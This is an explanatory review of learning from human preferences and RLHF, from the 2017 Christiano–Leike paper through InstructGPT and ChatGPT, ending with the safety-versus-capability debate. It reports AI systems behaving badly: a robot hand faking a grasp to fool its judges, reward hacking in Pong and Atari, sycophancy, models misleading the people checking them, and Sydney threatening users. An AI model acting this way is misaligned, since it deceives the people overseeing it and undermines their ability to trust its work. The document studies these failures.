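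Work on distributional shift has turned towards deliberate attacks. The Consensus still defines robustness to include unfamiliar inputs, but its main evidence is a competition whose entrants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems. Amodei and colleagues had classed such attacks as a security problem outside their subject.

Safe exploration has nearly disappeared, although nobody has solved it. The Consensus covers general-purpose AI and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, where a mistake during learning can kill someone. Language models do much of their learning from text and in simulated settings, where most mistakes do little harm. Interruptibility, which was not on the list of five, is now one of ten principles for managing AI agents in a companion report.

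The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed since 2016. It originally referred to training an agent with only occasional human checks, because people's time is expensive. The Consensus uses the term for ways less capable systems might supervise more capable ones, for example by having two AI systems debate each other. Christiano and Amodei, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, helped propose debate in 2018, so the earlier work influenced the later work and does not merely resemble it. The Consensus also warns that such methods are not uniquely useful for safety, because a developer who can supervise a stronger system can also use the method to build one that people cannot reliably monitor.

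## Learning from human preferences: the method and the results

The third joint paper tested an idea that Amodei and colleagues had listed under scalable oversight. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. They trained the agents using a reward model, a neural network that learned to score behaviour from people's choices between short clips.

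### Goals that are hard to write down

Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to express as a formula. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Its reward function would have to score the cooking from the robot's sensor readings. It is not clear how to write such a function, although almost anyone can tell whether an egg is scrambled. A simpler formula would be open to reward hacking.

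OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), compares learning from human choices with using a hand-written reward function. The task was to make Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, do a backflip. The reward function took two hours to write. It multiplies the speed of the robot's backward roll by a factor that rises with the robot's height, the work its joints are doing and how fast it slides backwards. The robot trained with this function learned to flip, but much less elegantly than one trained on less than an hour of human choices.

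Demonstrations are another way to communicate a goal. An agent can copy an expert directly, or use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function that would explain the expert's behavior. But both methods require someone who can perform the task, and few people could demonstrate a backflip with a one-legged robot.

Another option is to have a person watch the agent and supply every reward, but this would take too much of the person's time in deep reinforcement learning, where agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Even the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated practice. Christiano and colleagues therefore had to reduce the amount of human feedback by several orders of magnitude.

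### What came from earlier research

The basic approach was five years old. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) were interested in swarms of robots, where an expert knows how the swarm should behave but can't say what each robot should be rewarded for. Their program shows the expert one complete attempt at a time, and the expert says whether it is better than the best so far. The program represents each attempt by the share of time the agent spent in each kind of situation. It weights the situations so that the attempts the expert preferred get higher totals, then uses the weights to choose the next attempt.

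Akrour and colleagues tried this on two small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. After about 15 comparisons, the program performed as well as a method that started from an expert's demonstration. The "expert" in these tests was a fixed rule, such as preferring the car that reached the top sooner.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, also published in 2012, replaced whole attempts with short clips, which they thought would be easier for people to judge. Both clips in a pair started from the same state, and most were ten time steps long. One of their methods for choosing informative questions, "query by disagreement", draws two policies that fit the answers so far and asks about a situation in which they would behave differently. A slower method estimates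 how much the program would learn from each possible answer. On the hill-climbing problem, the slower method did as well with 50 questions as random choice did with more than 500, though on two of their four problems choosing the questions hardly helped. The expert answering the questions was also a computer program.

In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues allowed for users who make mistakes, and taught Nao, a small humanoid robot, to reach a target pose such as a raised hand. The robot needed about 10 comparisons when it had 13 possible states and 24 when it had 20.

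The 2017 paper took its overall approach from Akrour's group and its use of short clips from Wilson's, and worked at a larger scale. The earlier programs assumed that a person's preferences followed a fairly simple formula, usually a weighted sum of features. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the policy and the reward, and applied them to robots with dozens of moving parts and to games that the agent saw only as pixels. Their judges were mostly contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm. The judges made about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had collected, but this took less than ten times as much human time because the clips were short.

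NIPS 2017, the conference that accepted the paper, published comments from three reviewers. One called the method a trivial extension of earlier work, another called it rather incremental, and the third predicted that it would get a lot of attention. The criticism was fair as far as the algorithm went, since nearly all of its parts already existed. But nobody had shown that a few thousand choices by ordinary people were enough to train a deep network whose scores an agent could safely try to maximize for millions of steps, and in some of the experiments that many choices were not enough.

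### The three processes

The method runs three processes in parallel:

- The agent acts in its environment. The reward model scores each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of this predicted reward.
- The program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person. The person answers that the left or the right clip is better, that they are tied, or "can't tell".
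- The program refits the reward model to all the answers it has stored, and the agent starts using the updated model.

The processes run asynchronously, so the agent keeps practising while the person is thinking, and its reward function changes as new answers arrive. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods for the agent because these work better with a changing reward. For the Atari games they used A2C, the on-policy algorithm that later failed DeepMind's off-switch test, and for the robots they used trust region policy optimisation.

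An agent trained from the start on the scores of an untrained reward model could learn a bad policy and never recover, so the program began with comparisons between clips of an agent acting at random. These made up a quarter of all comparisons for the robots and the first 500 for the games, where the reward model trained on them before the agent started learning. New comparisons became less frequent as training went on but never stopped, because a better agent gets into situations that the early clips did not cover.

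Unlike in Wilson's work, the two clips in a pair usually start from different states, because nobody can reset an Atari game to an arbitrary position that a player would reach. One clip may therefore show an agent that is already winning. The contractors' instructions were therefore to ignore how the agent got into its situation and to choose the clip "in which better things happen".

### From choices to rewards

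A person's answer is a choice between two clips, but the agent needs a number for every step. To get from one to the other, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people are more likely to choose the clip with the higher total reward. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip 1 and clip 2. The predicted probability that the person chooses clip 1 is

P₁ = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

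and the probability of clip 2 is P₂ = 1 − P₁. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after two authors who published it in 1952. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

If the predicted rewards add up to 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, the model predicts that a person will prefer clip 1 with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) ≈ 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between them. The comparisons therefore don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so the program shifts the rewards to average zero and scales them to a constant spread before passing them to the agent.

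People also press the wrong key or lose concentration, however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the prediction in the example to

0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708

or about 71%. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

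loss = −[μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln P₂]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ record the answer. They are 1 and 0 if the person chose clip 1, 0 and 1 if the person chose clip 2, and 0.5 each for a tie. The program discards the comparison if the person can't tell. In the example, the possible answers give these losses:

| Answer | Loss from the 73% prediction | Loss from the 71% prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 is better | 0.31 | 0.35 |
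| Clip 2 is better | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| Tie | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Can't tell | none | none |

If the person chooses clip 2, the loss is large, and training raises the predicted rewards of the steps in clip 2 and lowers those in clip 1. One choice doesn't show which moment in the clip the person liked, but over hundreds of comparisons, the moments that appear often in preferred clips end up with high rewards. The owner of the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and collects it again would reject clips of dumping whenever they were paired with clips of cleaning, so dumping would get a negative reward without anyone having to specify it.

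The error assumption makes little difference in this example, but it matters when the model is confident. Suppose the totals differ by 10 and the person chooses the lower one by accident. The loss is about 10 without the assumption, and a few slips like this could distort the whole reward model. The assumption reduces the loss to about 3 and keeps it from going much higher. Akrour and colleagues had made the opposite assumption in 2014, that people err only when the two options are close. That is reasonable for a careful expert, but less so for a contractor who has been watching one-second clips for hours.

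### Several reward models, and which clips to show

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models instead of one and averaged their scores. Each model learned from its own random sample of the stored comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared more than once and others not at all. The program used the comparisons left out of each model's sample, about 37% of the total, to check whether that model was memorising answers. If the loss on these comparisons rose above 1.5 times the training loss, the program increased a penalty on large network weights, and if it fell below 1.1 times the training loss, the program reduced the penalty.

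The three models also helped to choose the questions. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had each model predict the person's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the models give clip 1 probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, at least two of them must be wrong, and the person's answer will help to correct them. If all three say 50%, the clips are probably about equally good, and the answer would help less.

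Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation. Ideally, the program would estimate how much each answer would improve the agent's behaviour, as Akrour's group had tried to do for much smaller problems.

### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested the method mainly on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. The tasks were eight simulated robotics problems, such as making a two-legged walker or a four-legged "ant" move to the right, and seven Atari games.

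The researchers had to keep the environments from revealing the hidden reward to the agent. Ending an episode when the robot fell over would have revealed that falling mattered, so they removed such endings and put a penalty in the hidden reward instead. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen. For the robots, they dropped the usual penalty for using too much force, because a person watching a clip cannot see force.

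The contractors got a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and for the Atari games they first had to play for five minutes. They answered the average question in three to five seconds, so each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. The instructions were quite specific. For Hopper, for example, they had to favour the robot that moved further to the right and use its height to break ties. The experiments therefore tested whether people could pass on a goal already put into words, not whether the method could discover what people want.

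Christiano and colleagues compared human answers with synthetic ones, which a program generated by checking which clip had earned more true reward. On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 answers of either kind nearly matched one trained on the true reward, although learning was less stable. Depending on the task, a human answer was between half as useful as a synthetic one and equally useful. The ant did better with human answers, apparently because the contractors had been asked to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which helped it learn to walk.

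Agents trained on 1,400 synthetic answers did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. One of the NIPS reviewers found this suspicious, since the synthetic answers came from the true reward and could only contain less information. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward. In the conference version, they added that the difference might come from the scale of the rewards or from a setting that encourages exploration. Some independent support for their first explanation comes from a programmer named Rahtz, who rebuilt the system in a project called *learning from human preferences*. He noticed that a reward model trained on synthetic answers for Pong seemed to give a small reward whenever the agent hit the ball, although the game gives a reward only for winning a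 point.

The Atari games were harder. With synthetic answers, the results fell into four groups:

- In BeamRider and Pong, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with 3,300 answers.
- In Seaquest and Qbert, it got near that level but learned more slowly.
- In Space Invaders and Breakout, it never got there, though it improved a good deal.
- In Enduro, a racing game, it learned poorly, as did the ordinary agent, because a car that steers at random hardly ever overtakes anyone.

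Human judges gave 5,500 answers for each game. In most games, the results were similar to or slightly worse than those from the same number of synthetic answers, and often about as good as those from 40% fewer synthetic answers. In Enduro, however, the judges rewarded any progress towards passing another car. This gave the agent something to learn from long before it could overtake, and it beat the agent trained on the game's own score.

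In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were more negative about Qbert and Breakout, writing that the system "failed to work at all" in games like these.

Each human-feedback curve on these standard tasks comes from a single run, whereas each synthetic-feedback curve averages five runs for the robotics tasks and three for the games. One of the authors judged two of the robotics tasks because time was short. A single run is weak evidence in deep reinforcement learning. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz describes getting a very simple task to work, moving a dot to the middle of a square, and then repeating the run three times with the same settings. Only one of the three succeeded. The general finding that human choices can train these agents is fairly safe because it holds across many tasks, but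 the difference between human and synthetic feedback on any one task could easily be due to chance.

### Backflips and their price

Christiano and colleagues also taught three behaviours for which no reward function existed:

- Hopper learned to do one backflip after another and land upright each time, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.
- Half-Cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg, from 800 comparisons in under an hour.
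- The Enduro car learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, from about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the scenery confused it.

The method was meant for these tasks, but they are also the hardest to assess because there is no true reward to measure against. The evidence is a set of videos, which the authors judged themselves. Rahtz did reproduce the Enduro behaviour with human answers in about two and a half hours, using a version of the game with a time limit so that the weather never changed.

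The people in these experiments saw very little of what the agents did. In an Atari game, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips come to 275,000 steps out of 50 million, or about 0.55%. Christiano and colleagues put the share at about 0.1% in the abstract on the conference's website and at less than 1% in the paper itself.

Feedback was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run needed about five hours of labour, costing $36 at the US minimum wage, and a day on a rented computer, costing about $25. They concluded that reducing the human effort further would bring diminishing returns, because the computing already cost nearly as much. The estimate covers one successful run and excludes earlier failures. Rahtz expected the reproduction to take three months, but it took eight and used about $850 of computing.

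### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues ran ablations to find out which parts of the method mattered. They removed or changed one part at a time and trained new agents on synthetic answers.

Collecting all the human feedback at the start, instead of throughout training, harmed the results most visibly. The reward model then learned only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised this part sometimes behaved bizarrely. Feedback has to continue throughout training because the agent's behaviour keeps changing.

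On the robot tasks, the method also needed many more comparisons to reach the same results when judges compared single frames instead of clips. Longer clips gave the reward model more information than shorter ones, but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand what they were looking at, so cutting clips below a second or two hardly saved any time. The clips used were therefore about as short as was useful.

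Another test replaced comparisons with scores. The program gave the reward model each clip's true total reward, and the model learned to predict it. On the robotics tasks, scores worked much worse than comparisons, even though a score contains more information. This was probably because rewards in those tasks vary widely in size and are hard to predict exactly. In the Atari games, where the program had already reduced every reward to roughly its sign, neither method was consistently better. These tests used perfect scores, but people found it much harder to give consistent scores than consistent comparisons, so the case for asking people to compare is stronger than the results suggest.

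The method for choosing questions was disappointing because, on some tasks, picking the pairs on which the three models disagreed led to worse results than picking pairs at random. Rahtz also had more success with random pairs, and wondered whether picking by disagreement favors strange clips over common situations. The mixed result was not entirely new, since Wilson's group had found its own selection methods much more useful on some problems than on others.

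Christiano and colleagues ran two further tests, one with a single reward model and one without the penalty on large weights. The single-model test also had to use random questions, because choosing questions by disagreement requires several models, so it should be compared with the random-question test rather than the full method. Rahtz's version suggests that neither multiple reward models nor the penalty is essential on easier tasks. It had one reward model, no penalty, no 10% error assumption and a constant question rate, yet it still learned Pong from synthetic answers and Enduro from human ones.

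### Qbert, Pong and the robot hand

In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour. The agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, although agents trained on synthetic answers eventually did almost as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward model could evidently represent the goal, so the problem was probably the human answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch. They ran the human version only once, so the failure may also have been bad luck.

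The failure in Pong happened when feedback stopped early. The agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept the ball going back and forth in extremely long rallies. Leike and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. An agent that keeps exploring after feedback ends reaches situations that no person has judged. If the reward model scores those situations too highly, the agent learns to seek them out. A person still giving feedback could have rated the long rallies poorly. Reward hacking affects learned reward functions as well as handwritten ones, as Amodei and colleagues had warned, but learned ones are easier to correct while people are still giving feedback.

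OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The reward model had learned what the judges approved of, but the judges were wrong. More comparisons from the same camera would have strengthened the mistake. The researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

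That fix required somebody to notice the trick, which is not hard when the task is picking up an object. OpenAI acknowledged that the method is only as good as the human judge's sense of what correct behaviour looks like. The method greatly reduced the human effort needed for oversight, but it did little for tasks in which people cannot tell good work from bad.

### Whether people judge clips by their total reward

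The formula assumes that a person compares only what happens within the two clips and ignores what is likely to happen next. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues questioned this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). They imagined one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall and another of a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The scrape lowers the second clip's reward, while the first clip ends before the crash, so the formula ranks the first clip higher, although most people would choose the second.

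They proposed that people respond to regret, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − [R + V(end)]

where R is the total reward in the clip, and V is the most reward the agent could still collect from the state at the start or end of the clip. Take a task in which every step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal. Clip 1 shows two steps towards the goal and clip 2 shows two steps away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so the 2017 formula gives each a 50% chance. But clip 1 has a regret of 0, while clip 2 has a regret of 4, because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. Putting regret into the same kind of formula, with lower regret preferred, gives clip 1 a 98% chance.

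Knox and colleagues collected human choices in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than total reward did. It also led to policies that fitted people's preferences better. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is doubtful for anything difficult. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the two formulas are equivalent if both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. The clips used in 2017 rarely started in the same state.

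If the assumption is wrong, it is puzzling that the method worked so well. Part of the answer may be that the contractors were told to judge only what they saw in the clip, which brought their judgements closer to the formula. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers a more general explanation. If people judge by regret, the network learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, rather than a reward. Using this as a reward still makes the same policies optimal, and it makes learning easier because the agent finds out at once whether an action was a mistake. A NIPS reviewer had guessed in 2017 that something like this might be happening. It could explain why training on human answers sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, but not why training on synthetic answers did, since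 those were based on total reward.

Knox and colleagues also warn that a network learns these values only approximately. If its errors make the rewards around some loop of states add up to a positive total, an agent may do better by repeating the loop than by finishing the task. Most later work on RLHF, including the training of language models, kept the 2017 formula.

### Whether the reward model learned the goal

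The same reviewer asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. The 2017 experiments do not show this, because they measured the agent's performance rather than the reward model's accuracy. An agent that trains alongside its reward model gets corrections whenever it goes wrong, so it may behave well even if another agent trained on the final reward model would not.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the reward model at the end of training and using it to train a new agent from scratch. They used synthetic answers and Half-Cheetah, one of the robots from the 2017 paper. More practice between rounds of questions improved the original agent's performance but worsened the new agent's. They attribute this to the skilled agent producing mostly good clips, so that the reward model learns to distinguish good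 running from slightly better running and gives little useful guidance to a new agent that cannot yet stand. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues had briefly tried the same test in the 2018 follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, and also found failures.

In a small grid world, McKinney and colleagues found that averaging five reward models solved the problem. With a single model, almost half of the new agents did much worse than the originals, because the model gave high rewards to places the original agent had seldom visited. Averaging reduced these errors. It made almost no difference to the original agents, so an ablation like the one in 2017, which scored only those agents, would not have shown the benefit. The environments and rewards were simple, and McKinney and colleagues did not know whether averaging would work at a larger scale.

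## What followed from the preference work, and whether it served safety or capability

OpenAI and DeepMind presented the 2017 paper as the first of several. OpenAI wrote that the two organisations planned to keep working together on long-term safety, and Leike and colleagues called the collaboration "ongoing". The collaboration produced one more paper on the method, in November 2018. By then OpenAI was already trying the method on language models, and four years later the method helped produce ChatGPT. People who care about AI safety have argued ever since whether the work did more for safety or for the companies selling AI.

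### Adding demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues, four of them at DeepMind and two at OpenAI, wanted to fix two weaknesses of learning from comparisons. A person choosing between clips gives the agent only a few hundred bits of information an hour (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), and can judge only what the agent happens to do. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. An agent that starts by moving at random almost never gets that far, so the clips rarely show any good play for the person to prefer.

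Their remedy was to start with demonstrations. An expert plays several games, and the agent learns to copy the moves. Training then continues with comparisons and a reward model, as in 2017. The expert's games stay in the agent's memory, and training keeps pushing the agent to value the expert's moves above the alternatives by a fixed margin. In some runs the program also generated comparisons automatically, by pairing an early clip of the agent with a clip of the expert and recording the expert's as better.

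"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" (2018) tested agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons in nine games, including three chosen because they are hard to explore: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In most runs, the judge was a program that looked up the true score. With only about 1,000 comparisons, the agent beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. It became better than human players at Pong and Enduro, which an agent that only copies people cannot do. Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Qbert, where human feedback had failed in 2017, an agent trained on demonstrations and 1,100 synthetic comparisons did better than one trained on 6,800 comparisons alone. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, probably because the expert was not very good at it.

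Human judges beat the program in only one game, BeamRider, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The judges, who seem to have been trying to help, favoured clips in which the agent appeared to be exploring in a promising direction, and the agent then got stuck repeating those moves. In Montezuma's Revenge they also marked the agent down for dying, although dying doesn't lower the game's score. Rewarding progress in this way had helped in Enduro in 2017, so its effect varies.

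The most important result for later work concerns reward hacking. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on frozen reward models from successful runs, a test that McKinney's group later extended. No new agent did significantly better than the original, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In the three hard games the new agents did much worse, and their predicted reward rose while their true score collapsed. Such exploits didn't last when a judge kept answering questions during training, so Ibarz and colleagues concluded that live feedback is effective against reward hacking in Atari games. Live feedback works only if the exploit looks bad to the judge, as it usually does in an Atari game.

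### The end of the collaboration

In a March 2018 interview, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike said that follow-up work with OpenAI was under way and that he hoped the two labs would find more projects to share. But the November paper seems to have been the last they wrote together on learning from preferences. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's own research agenda for the method, came out the same month and had no author from OpenAI, and OpenAI's papers applying the method to language models had none from DeepMind.

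Neither lab seems to have announced an end to the collaboration. In April 2019, *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019) still listed trust and cooperation between AI labs among the aims of OpenAI's policy work. Geoffrey Irving, one of two OpenAI researchers who co-wrote the 2018 paper, moved to DeepMind later that year. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in early 2021, according to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan). The method therefore kept passing between the labs, though now through hiring. The labs have since worked together, along with Anthropic and others, on a different safety problem, monitoring the reasoning that AI systems write out (Google DeepMind, 2025).

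### From Atari to ChatGPT

Christiano wanted to move on to language from the start. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he recalls that he and Alec Radford built a prototype in mid-2017 with an older kind of language model, but that it was not promising enough to scale up. Irving started a larger team in 2018.

In the language version, a person compares two replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score replies. The developer then trains the language model to write replies that score well, usually with the reward model held fixed for long stretches. This is close to the arrangement that failed in Atari, so OpenAI's researchers added a penalty for drifting away from the original model. For a prompt x and a reply y, the quantity to maximise is

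r(x, y) − β·ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives that reply, π₀(y | x) is the probability that it would have done so before this training, and β sets the price of drifting. Suppose a reply had a probability of 1 in 1,000 and now has a probability of 1 in 10. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the reply loses about 0.46. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text that people have judged, where the reward model is most reliable.

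Comparing complete replies to one prompt also largely avoids the dispute over regret, because the regret formula and the 2017 formula agree for such replies. The dispute still applies to longer conversations, where nobody can predict what the user will type next.

Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown from the 2017 paper, published the first results in 2019. Their models could continue a text in a requested style after about 5,000 comparisons, but when asked to summarise articles, they mostly learned to copy whole sentences. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, again including Christiano and Amodei, did better in 2020. People preferred their smaller model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. Training too hard against the reward model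 eventually made the summaries worse, as had happened with the Atari agents.

In 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 given extra training to follow instructions. Christiano and Leike helped write the paper describing it. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT, which it released that November.

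RLHF is still used, but as one part of a longer process. Developers now do much of their reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way in early 2025 on mathematics and code. It used reward models based on human preferences to train for helpfulness and harmlessness, which no program can check. AI systems also do more of the judging. In August 2026, Irving, who now runs a research organisation called Resolution, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast that the leading labs plan to train a model to have a good character, have models help supervise one another, and monitor the results closely. OpenAI's trouble with goblins shows that learned rewards still have their old weakness.

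### Known limits

Any system trained this way depends on the people who judge its behaviour, the reward model that generalises from their judgements, and the model that learns from the reward model's scores. Each can fail even if the other two work well.

The people who judge a model's answers may approve of the wrong ones. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in five leading AI assistants. They also found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

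A 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues is more worrying, because the judges were trying to catch mistakes. The researchers gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers. After RLHF, the model was no more accurate, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24% on questions about long texts and 18% on programming problems. The robot hand in front of the camera misled its judges in a similar way, but drawing white lines on the picture can't fix the problem here.

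Reward models also have trouble when judges disagree. If 60% of judges prefer a blunt reply and 40% a gentle one, the formula from 2017 scores the blunt reply about 0.4 higher, and a model that simply maximises the score will be blunt with everyone. More data would make the 0.4 estimate more precise but would not change this behaviour.

Finally, good behaviour may not carry over to new tasks. Irving told Reed about Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained in about 2022 to answer factual questions without being racist. When the team taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote horrible poems about racism. Irving recalled debating this problem with Amodei at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, when Amodei expected good behaviour to generalise as models grew and Irving doubted it. Newer models generalise much better, but Irving still does not think developers should rely on this.

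Leike told Filan in 2023 that RLHF will not scale to systems far beyond human ability, because it depends on people understanding in detail what the system is doing. Christiano has the same worry. Both defend the method as a step toward solving their original problem, but neither regards it as a solution.

### The charge

Critics accept that the 2017 authors meant well, but argue that RLHF was in practice capability research, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful or useful whether or not they are safe. They reason that RLHF made language models much more useful, that this usefulness attracted money and made companies hurry, and that the safety gained was small or would have come some other way.

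Christiano partly accepts this. In his interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he agreed that some degree of alignment makes AI systems much more usable, and so adds to every other risk they bring. The disagreement is largely about the size of this effect.

### How much more useful RLHF made the models

InstructGPT outperformed a model more than a hundred times its size, but that result doesn't show how much the preference work contributed, because InstructGPT combined two kinds of training. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate good answers written by people, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano argues in his essay that imitation alone works nearly as well. On that view, ChatGPT would have been about as successful without the 2017 method.

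Christiano's main critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared. In the comments, he and Christiano argued over two OpenAI models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers, including model outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, and had trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model. Christiano thought the newer model's improvement was real but modest. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the underlying data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward model. It also misses much of what human feedback contributed, because text-davinci-002 had already learned from people's ratings.

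Habryka thought that RLHF mattered most for stopping a chatbot from saying things that would embarrass its owner. The example was Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, which became notorious for threatening users. Habryka relied on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". But another commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

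The premise holds for human feedback broadly, but it is weaker for the reward model, the part the 2017 paper scaled up. The clearest evidence that the reward model added something comes from Stiennon's work on summaries, where a model trained with it outperformed a much larger one trained only by imitation. Nobody has shown that this advantage over imitation determined whether ChatGPT succeeded.

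### How much money and haste followed

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release. Habryka guessed that it had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano at first found the $10 billion unreasonable, but accepted it once Habryka explained how broadly he was defining investment. Christiano estimated that a 2% to 5% increase in that investment might bring human-level AI forward by a week or two, and that holding back ChatGPT altogether might have delayed it by one to four weeks.

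Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money was several times more likely than most AI spending to go directly into the race for human-level AI, and there was some chance ChatGPT had made that race much worse by bringing in Google and Microsoft. In her history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that Google's leaders had declined to pool the company's computing for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them, which gives some support to his point about Google. Still, every number in the exchange is a guess, and the two men were arguing about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole. RLHF was one part of that product, and the 2017 paper was a smaller part.

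Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to its ease of use and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. People would have noticed eventually, and he told Patel that a later shock would have left less time to prepare. Even so, he thought the attention ChatGPT drew to AI had probably done more harm than good, though he was unsure. He estimated that his own work between 2017 and 2020 contributed a few tenths of a percent of AI progress, or a few days' worth.

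That figure includes his work on training language models, which suggests a stronger version of the charge. In a filmed conversation between Anthropic's co-founders, Amodei said that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because smaller ones were not smart enough for it. If so, the preference work influenced GPT-2 and GPT-3 as well as the chatbot built on them. Christiano also thinks safety researchers' part in training language models is a better argument against their work than RLHF is.

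Amodei's recollection probably overstates the role of safety in scaling. Radford had built the first GPT for reasons unrelated to safety, and according to Hao, other leaders at OpenAI wanted larger models to test a scientific hunch and raise the company's profile. Anthropic sells language models and benefits from a history in which scaling and safety go together. But Amodei led much of the scaling, and he told Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model that people could give feedback to, so his stated motive belongs in the account.

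### What safety gained

In the essay, Christiano defends RLHF mainly on the grounds that it made other research possible. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements, and so had no interest in how such training might fail. Once the method worked, they could study real failures like sycophancy. RLHF also provided the parts for more ambitious methods, such as debate between AI systems, and he argues that someone had to build the basic version before anyone could improve on it.

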